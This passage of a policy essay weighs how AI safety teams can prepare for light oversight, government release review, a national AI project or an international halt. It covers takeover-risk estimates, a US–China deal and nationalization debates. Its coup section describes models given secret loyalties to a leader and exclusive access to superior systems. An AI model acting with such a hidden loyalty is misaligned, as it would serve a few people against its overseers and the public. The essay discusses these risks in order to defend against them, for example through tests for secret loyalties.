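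Verification technology has the fewest users today, but domestic regulators could start using it before any treaty is signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he listed would require companies to use, for instance, 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. Inspectors would need equipment that can distinguish the two uses to enforce that rule.

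Law and policy work transfers least well between scenarios. A bill to fund CAISI would do little for a national project, and CAISI would have little use for a plan for that project's safety board. Whistleblower protection is an exception, because an employee may need it whether the employer is a company or a government agency. OpenAI and Kokotajlo both ask for it, though they disagree about much else.

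### Greenblatt's plans

A government's formal role doesn't determine how much time anyone gets for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from political will instead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, which a published abstract of the essay summarizes as follows:

| Plan | Who acts | Time bought for safety work |
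|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | Little, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. By these estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 0.7 percentage points. He still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend on a company's staff and leaders. Under Plan E, the main task is to create political will.

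Plans C and D can both happen under the same light government oversight, but in Plan C the company's executives give up months of their lead, while in Plan D they hardly listen to safety concerns. A team inside a company therefore has to guess what both the president and its own chief executive would do.

None of the five plans closely matches release review. The 30 days in the June order are shorter than the two-month minimum in Greenblatt's range for Plan C, and they are for cyber tests, so they provide almost no time for alignment work. An official who wanted a review to provide time for safety work would have to specify what the developer should do during the delay.

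In July 2026, the AI Futures Project reused Greenblatt's letters in a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which he helped write. It presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Some of the other letters changed meaning, so anyone who mentions "Plan B" should probably specify which version they mean. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI projects to gain time, Plan C means using up the American lead, Plan D is the race to superintelligence, and a new Plan S is a complete shutdown.

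The new Plan A is a deal between the United States and China. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the two countries would:

1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips;
2. find the existing chips, of which the AI Futures Project thinks they could locate 98.5 percent;
3. move the chips into data centers that each side may inspect;
4. raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts;
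5. allow superintelligence around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment by then.

In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the project's team says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Greenblatt also thinks it unlikely, but he argues that even a partial or badly executed version would help, because verification and openness about research provide much of the benefit on their own. If he is right, an engineer's work on verification can be useful even if the whole plan isn't carried out.

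In *AI 2040*, developers would also publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that others could check the models' safety. This would end the need for a team that had spent years helping a company keep its research methods secret, although model weights would still need protection.

The main technical objection is that the deal lets danger build up. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that AI software would stand still from about 2030 while computing power grew roughly 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. If the deal collapsed then, each side could race to superintelligence with 10,000 times the computing power it had when the deal began. The project's answer is that both countries would destroy the data centers built since the deal. But in its scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and AI systems in those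 data centers do much of the rest of the work, so a president would find it very hard to order the data centers destroyed.

In the comments on Zvi's post, someone who appears to be one of the scenario's authors puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens by 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a secret project reaches the level of the best experts undetected by then at only 10 percent. These estimates suggest that the deal is more likely to fail for political reasons than because of hidden chips. Yet most of the advice on preparing for a collapse is for engineers. Lawyers and diplomats could help by working out how the two countries would keep an agreement going through a crisis over Taiwan, or end it without an immediate race.

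A reader who commented on the project's announcement objected that the US government never takes over the AI companies in *AI 2040*. The reader argued that officials who believed superintelligence was coming wouldn't leave it in private hands, and that officials who didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China. This is too strong, since officials who feared the technology could instead regulate private companies strictly. But a deal and a takeover could easily happen together, and Chinese inspectors would then have to enter an American government site full of military secrets instead of a company's data center.

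### A choice among three projects

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team can spend two years on research tailored to one company's models, on evaluations that a government can use, or on verification technology. The team scores each project from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be in each future.

| | Light oversight | Release review | National project | Halt | Expected value | Largest regret |
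|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 40% | 15% | 10% | | |
| Company-specific research | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Government evaluations | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Verification technology | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2.9 | 7 |

The expected value of evaluations, which is their average score weighted by the probability of each future, is 0.35 × 4 + 0.40 × 8 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.10 × 5 = 6.0. Regret is how far a project's score falls below that of the best project for the future that actually happens. In a halt, company-specific research scores 1 and verification scores 9, so the regret for company-specific research is 8.

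Evaluations win on both measures, but only narrowly on the first. If the team thought light oversight had a 60 percent chance, release review 25, a national project 10 and a halt 5, company-specific research would lead by 6.55 to 5.25. Even with a national project and a halt fixed at 15 and 10 percent, company research overtakes evaluations once light oversight passes about 42 percent. Hardly anyone can tell a 35 percent chance from a 42 percent one in politics, so the team shouldn't put much weight on a lead of 0.4 points. The regrets are a better reason to choose evaluations because they don't depend on the probabilities.

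The same table also shows the most that scenario research could be worth. If the team knew which future was coming, it would pick the best project for that future and score 8, 8, 6 or 9. That averages 7.8, compared with the 6.0 it expects from evaluations, so scenario research can raise the expected score of this choice by at most 1.8 points. Since two years of evaluations are worth 6.0 points, 1.8 points equal about seven months of the team's work. Real studies would add less, because they fall far short of perfect knowledge. With the second set of probabilities, the limit is 1.3 points.

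Verification scores 3.1 points below evaluations in the table, but the scores only measure how useful the work is once a future has arrived. The best argument for verification is that it could also make a halt more likely. If the team's equipment raised the chance of a working halt by one percentage point, the team would have to value a halt at about 310 points more than the future it replaced to make up the difference. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would readily accept that value, but someone who mainly worries about cyberattacks wouldn't, and would be right to choose evaluations.

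The example also covers only one team, but a whole field should spread its people more widely. If a hundred teams ran the same calculation and all chose evaluations, nobody would have verification equipment ready for a halt. The hundredth team on evaluations would also add much less than the first team on verification. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* similarly argues for plans that succeed even if most of their parts fail, and calls Barnett and Scher's agenda the broadest published plan.

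### Signposts and prepared responses

A signpost helps only if the team would do something different after seeing it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Congress will vote within a few months on requiring government tests before release. The team gives the law a 10 percent chance of passing if light oversight is coming, 70 percent if release review is, and 40 percent in each of the other two futures.

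If the law passes, the team chooses evaluations, as it would have done anyway. If it fails, the chance of light oversight rises from 35 to 54 percent, and company-specific research becomes the better choice, by about 5.9 points to 5.2. A team that waits for the vote expects an average of 6.42 points across both results, instead of 6.0. Waiting for this signpost adds 0.42 points, less than a quarter of what perfect knowledge would add. If waiting would reduce the project's value by more than about 6.5 percent, the team should start on evaluations now.

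Most teams can do better than wait. They can begin with the robust option and write down in advance what would make them switch. At the end of 2026, such a list might look like this:

| Signpost | Points toward | Response to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| The accord's January 31 deadline passes and companies suffer nothing for missing it | Light oversight | Write findings for the company's board and its auditor |
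| Congress makes CAISI permanent and requires tests before release | Release review | Have tests that run on any developer's model |
| Officials ask rival developers to pool chips or staff | National project | Apply for clearances and offer draft rules for pausing a training run |
| Washington and Beijing exchange lists of their large data centers | International halt | Lend engineers to a verification project |

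The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, so that is a convenient date for teams to go through the list. A recommendation for permanent release reviews would be fairly strong evidence about which of the four futures is coming, but a speech about American leadership in AI would be almost no evidence, because the president would give it in any of them.

Some dramatic events are also weak evidence of what role the government will take. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican congressman, would require AI companies to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful models, according to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*. Congress might pass it as a first step toward a halt, as part of release review, or to look active after an incident, so its passage would not be proof that a halt is coming.

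Informal government control isn't written into law, but people inside a company can notice it by tracking who sees test results first, who attends release meetings and whose questions delay a launch. If an official starts to receive the results before the release committee does, that is a sign of such control, even if the organization chart hasn't changed.

A prepared response should be small enough that the team will do it. The six testers from the power-grid example could publish the parts of their method that don't depend on the company's secrets, keep a version of each report that an outsider can follow, and have two members apply for security clearances. This might take a few weeks, and most of it would be worth doing even if the government never stepped in.

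Larger organizations can also write plans for governments. Astral Codex Ten justifies *AI 2040* partly by citing the economist Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. The engineering behind such a plan takes longer than a crisis allows, however much a government spends. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology for monitoring data centers to need one or two years of work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

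### Seek state control, resist it or prepare for it

Safety teams can try to change the government's role as well as prepare for it, but they disagree about how it should change.

Adam Thierer argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work through repeated trial and failure. If the government owned AI companies, he argues, officials would choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and progress would stagnate. He also fears for free speech. He rejects "soft" nationalization too, but he uses the term for shareholdings and profit-sharing, not for Cheng and Katzke's long list of levers. Where AI causes real problems, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

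Thierer has a good case against officials choosing among technical approaches, because alignment researchers don't know which approach will work either. His argument is weaker on accidents. Trial and failure works when society survives the failures and learns from them, and the people who want a national project or a halt think a failure with superintelligence would be permanent. They also worry about competition. Thierer could answer that general rules would slow everyone equally. If those rules included tests before release, he and many safety advocates would nearly agree.

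Opposition to government stakes comes from other political directions too. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of embracing what they used to condemn as socialism. A safety organization that lobbied for government shareholdings would therefore make opponents on several sides, and the shareholdings by themselves would do little to make a model safer.

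In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should take over the companies entirely. He notes that some people who build AI think it has a real chance of killing everyone and keep building it, while outsiders can't see into the companies to judge whether the danger is real or just advertising. Either way, he thinks a few rich men shouldn't decide, and he calls this a question of sovereignty. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

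The legal part of this fails because the act no longer includes a power of seizure and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The political part has a deeper problem, which is that confiscation would hand AI companies' models to the same security state that Ackerman worries the companies are embedding themselves in. He could reply that voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive. This is a serious point, but it depends on elections, which a president with exclusive control of superintelligence could corrupt.

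Other proposals fall between these two positions. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. According to HeadTopics, a $7 trillion fund would hold the shares and pay everyone in the United States $1,000 a year, and the shares would also let the public block harmful decisions. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim takes as a model the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that ran dams and electricity on the Tennessee River after Congress rejected Henry Ford's bid for a site there. The state would manage computing power, electricity and data, while companies went on making products. Kim also mentions golden shares with a veto for public safety. A veto limited to safety would work well for release review if someone other than the president decided what counts as a safety reason.

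OpenAI's blueprint would give the government more information but no power over release. CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the developer would decide whether to release it and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Companies would also hire an independent auditor every year, and federal agencies would not use unevaluated models. In return, federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

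This serves OpenAI's interests, because it would keep the release decision and face one set of rules instead of several. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that elected governments, rather than companies, must determine the safeguards. The deadline is the weakest part. If CAISI didn't finish a test in time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a president who wanted no oversight could prevent it by cutting CAISI's budget.

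The best defense of the blueprint is that a government with no veto can't abuse one, which is more than a theoretical worry after the Fable 5 letter. Publication could also have some force, since a company that released a model against CAISI's published advice would look very bad in court after an accident. Anthropic supports a stronger rule. Ackerman reports that its draft bill would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse smaller harms, so he is unfair to read it as permission to kill 50. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether officials should ever be able to block a release. Evaluators should watch which view wins in Congress, because they would write mainly to inform the public under OpenAI's rule but would have to produce evidence that could survive a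 lawsuit under Anthropic's.

Many safety researchers would rather prepare without taking a side on nationalization, but their work can still help one side. Designing safety features for a national project makes the project easier to defend, while developing Bostrom's model of private companies with worldwide shareholders makes nationalization easier to oppose. Preparation is still a sensible default for researchers who are skilled at testing models rather than at politics, as long as they notice whom their work helps.

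### The danger of concentrated power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader.
- Someone who trains or alters a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain when the army or the government adopted it.
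- A few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

A president is best placed for the first, a company insider for the second, and either could manage the third. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo makes the related point that nuclear weapons are useful against foreign enemies but nearly useless for winning a political struggle at home, whereas superintelligence would be useful for both. The Manhattan Project is therefore a misleading precedent here, because Americans could let a few officials control the bomb with little risk that those officials would use it to stay in office.

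The risk of abuse depends on how many people would have to cooperate in it and whether any of them answers to someone else, so neither nationalization nor private ownership solves this problem. A company where only the chief executive can instruct the models is more dangerous than a public body where Congress can read the instructions given to the models. A secret government project under one loyal official may be worse than both.

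Some safety work reduces the danger no matter who controls advanced AI. Researchers can develop tests for secret loyalties in models, and developers can keep records that show who changed a model and how. Kokotajlo wants companies to disclose exactly what values they put into their systems. An organization that can't decide whether to seek or resist state control could reasonably start with this kind of work.

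Deciding who gets access to the best models is difficult because rules that keep them from terrorists also leave them in fewer hands, which makes a coup easier. Releasing them widely makes a coup harder but lets terrorists use them. One compromise would be to give the same models to several institutions with different interests, such as Congress, the courts, the main political parties and the executive branch, so that the president would not have far better advice than the others. But each additional user gives thieves another opportunity to steal the models, so people working on weight security and people worried about coups will sometimes want opposite policies.

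### Can talk of state control bring it about?

Describing scenarios of government control might also help bring them about. The Cairo Review argues that when the heads of AI companies describe their technology as decisive for civilization or close to a weapon, they make the case for exceptional state authority over it, up to control of the companies. It says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than others because he combines warnings about catastrophe with a call for democracies to stay ahead of their rivals. On this view, Anthropic conceded the basic argument for state control when it said Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

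Safety researchers who write about national projects could have the same effect. Officials do read these scenarios. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and researchers at the US AI Safety Institute used Cheng and Katzke's paper. An official who has never considered taking over a company might learn from such a paper which powers to use.

The reply to the concern that writing about state control encourages it is that governments have enough reasons of their own to consider it. The White House responded to Mythos's capabilities, which it would probably have discovered even if Anthropic had kept quiet. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic came from a dispute over contract terms that none of the main scenario sets had described, so the scenarios probably didn't cause it. If safety researchers stopped writing about state control, officials would still consider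 it in an emergency, but with fewer alternatives to choose from.

That is a good reason to keep writing, but how a scenario presents the choice still matters. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan in *AI 2040* and then criticized it, objected to its picture of a race with China. Zvi reports that Larsen answered that people in Washington already think and talk that way, and adds that readers would dismiss a scenario that ignored this. Larsen and Zvi are probably right about the audience. But if every plan adopts the race because officials believe in it, officials will keep finding their belief confirmed in the plans.

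Writers can reduce this effect with little effort. They can say what a government would lose by taking control, include a scenario in which it stays out and things go fairly well, and avoid calling AI a weapon when they mean that it could help someone make one. They can also put an expiry date on every power they recommend. An official who copied the idea would then have to remove the date deliberately, and someone in Congress might ask why.
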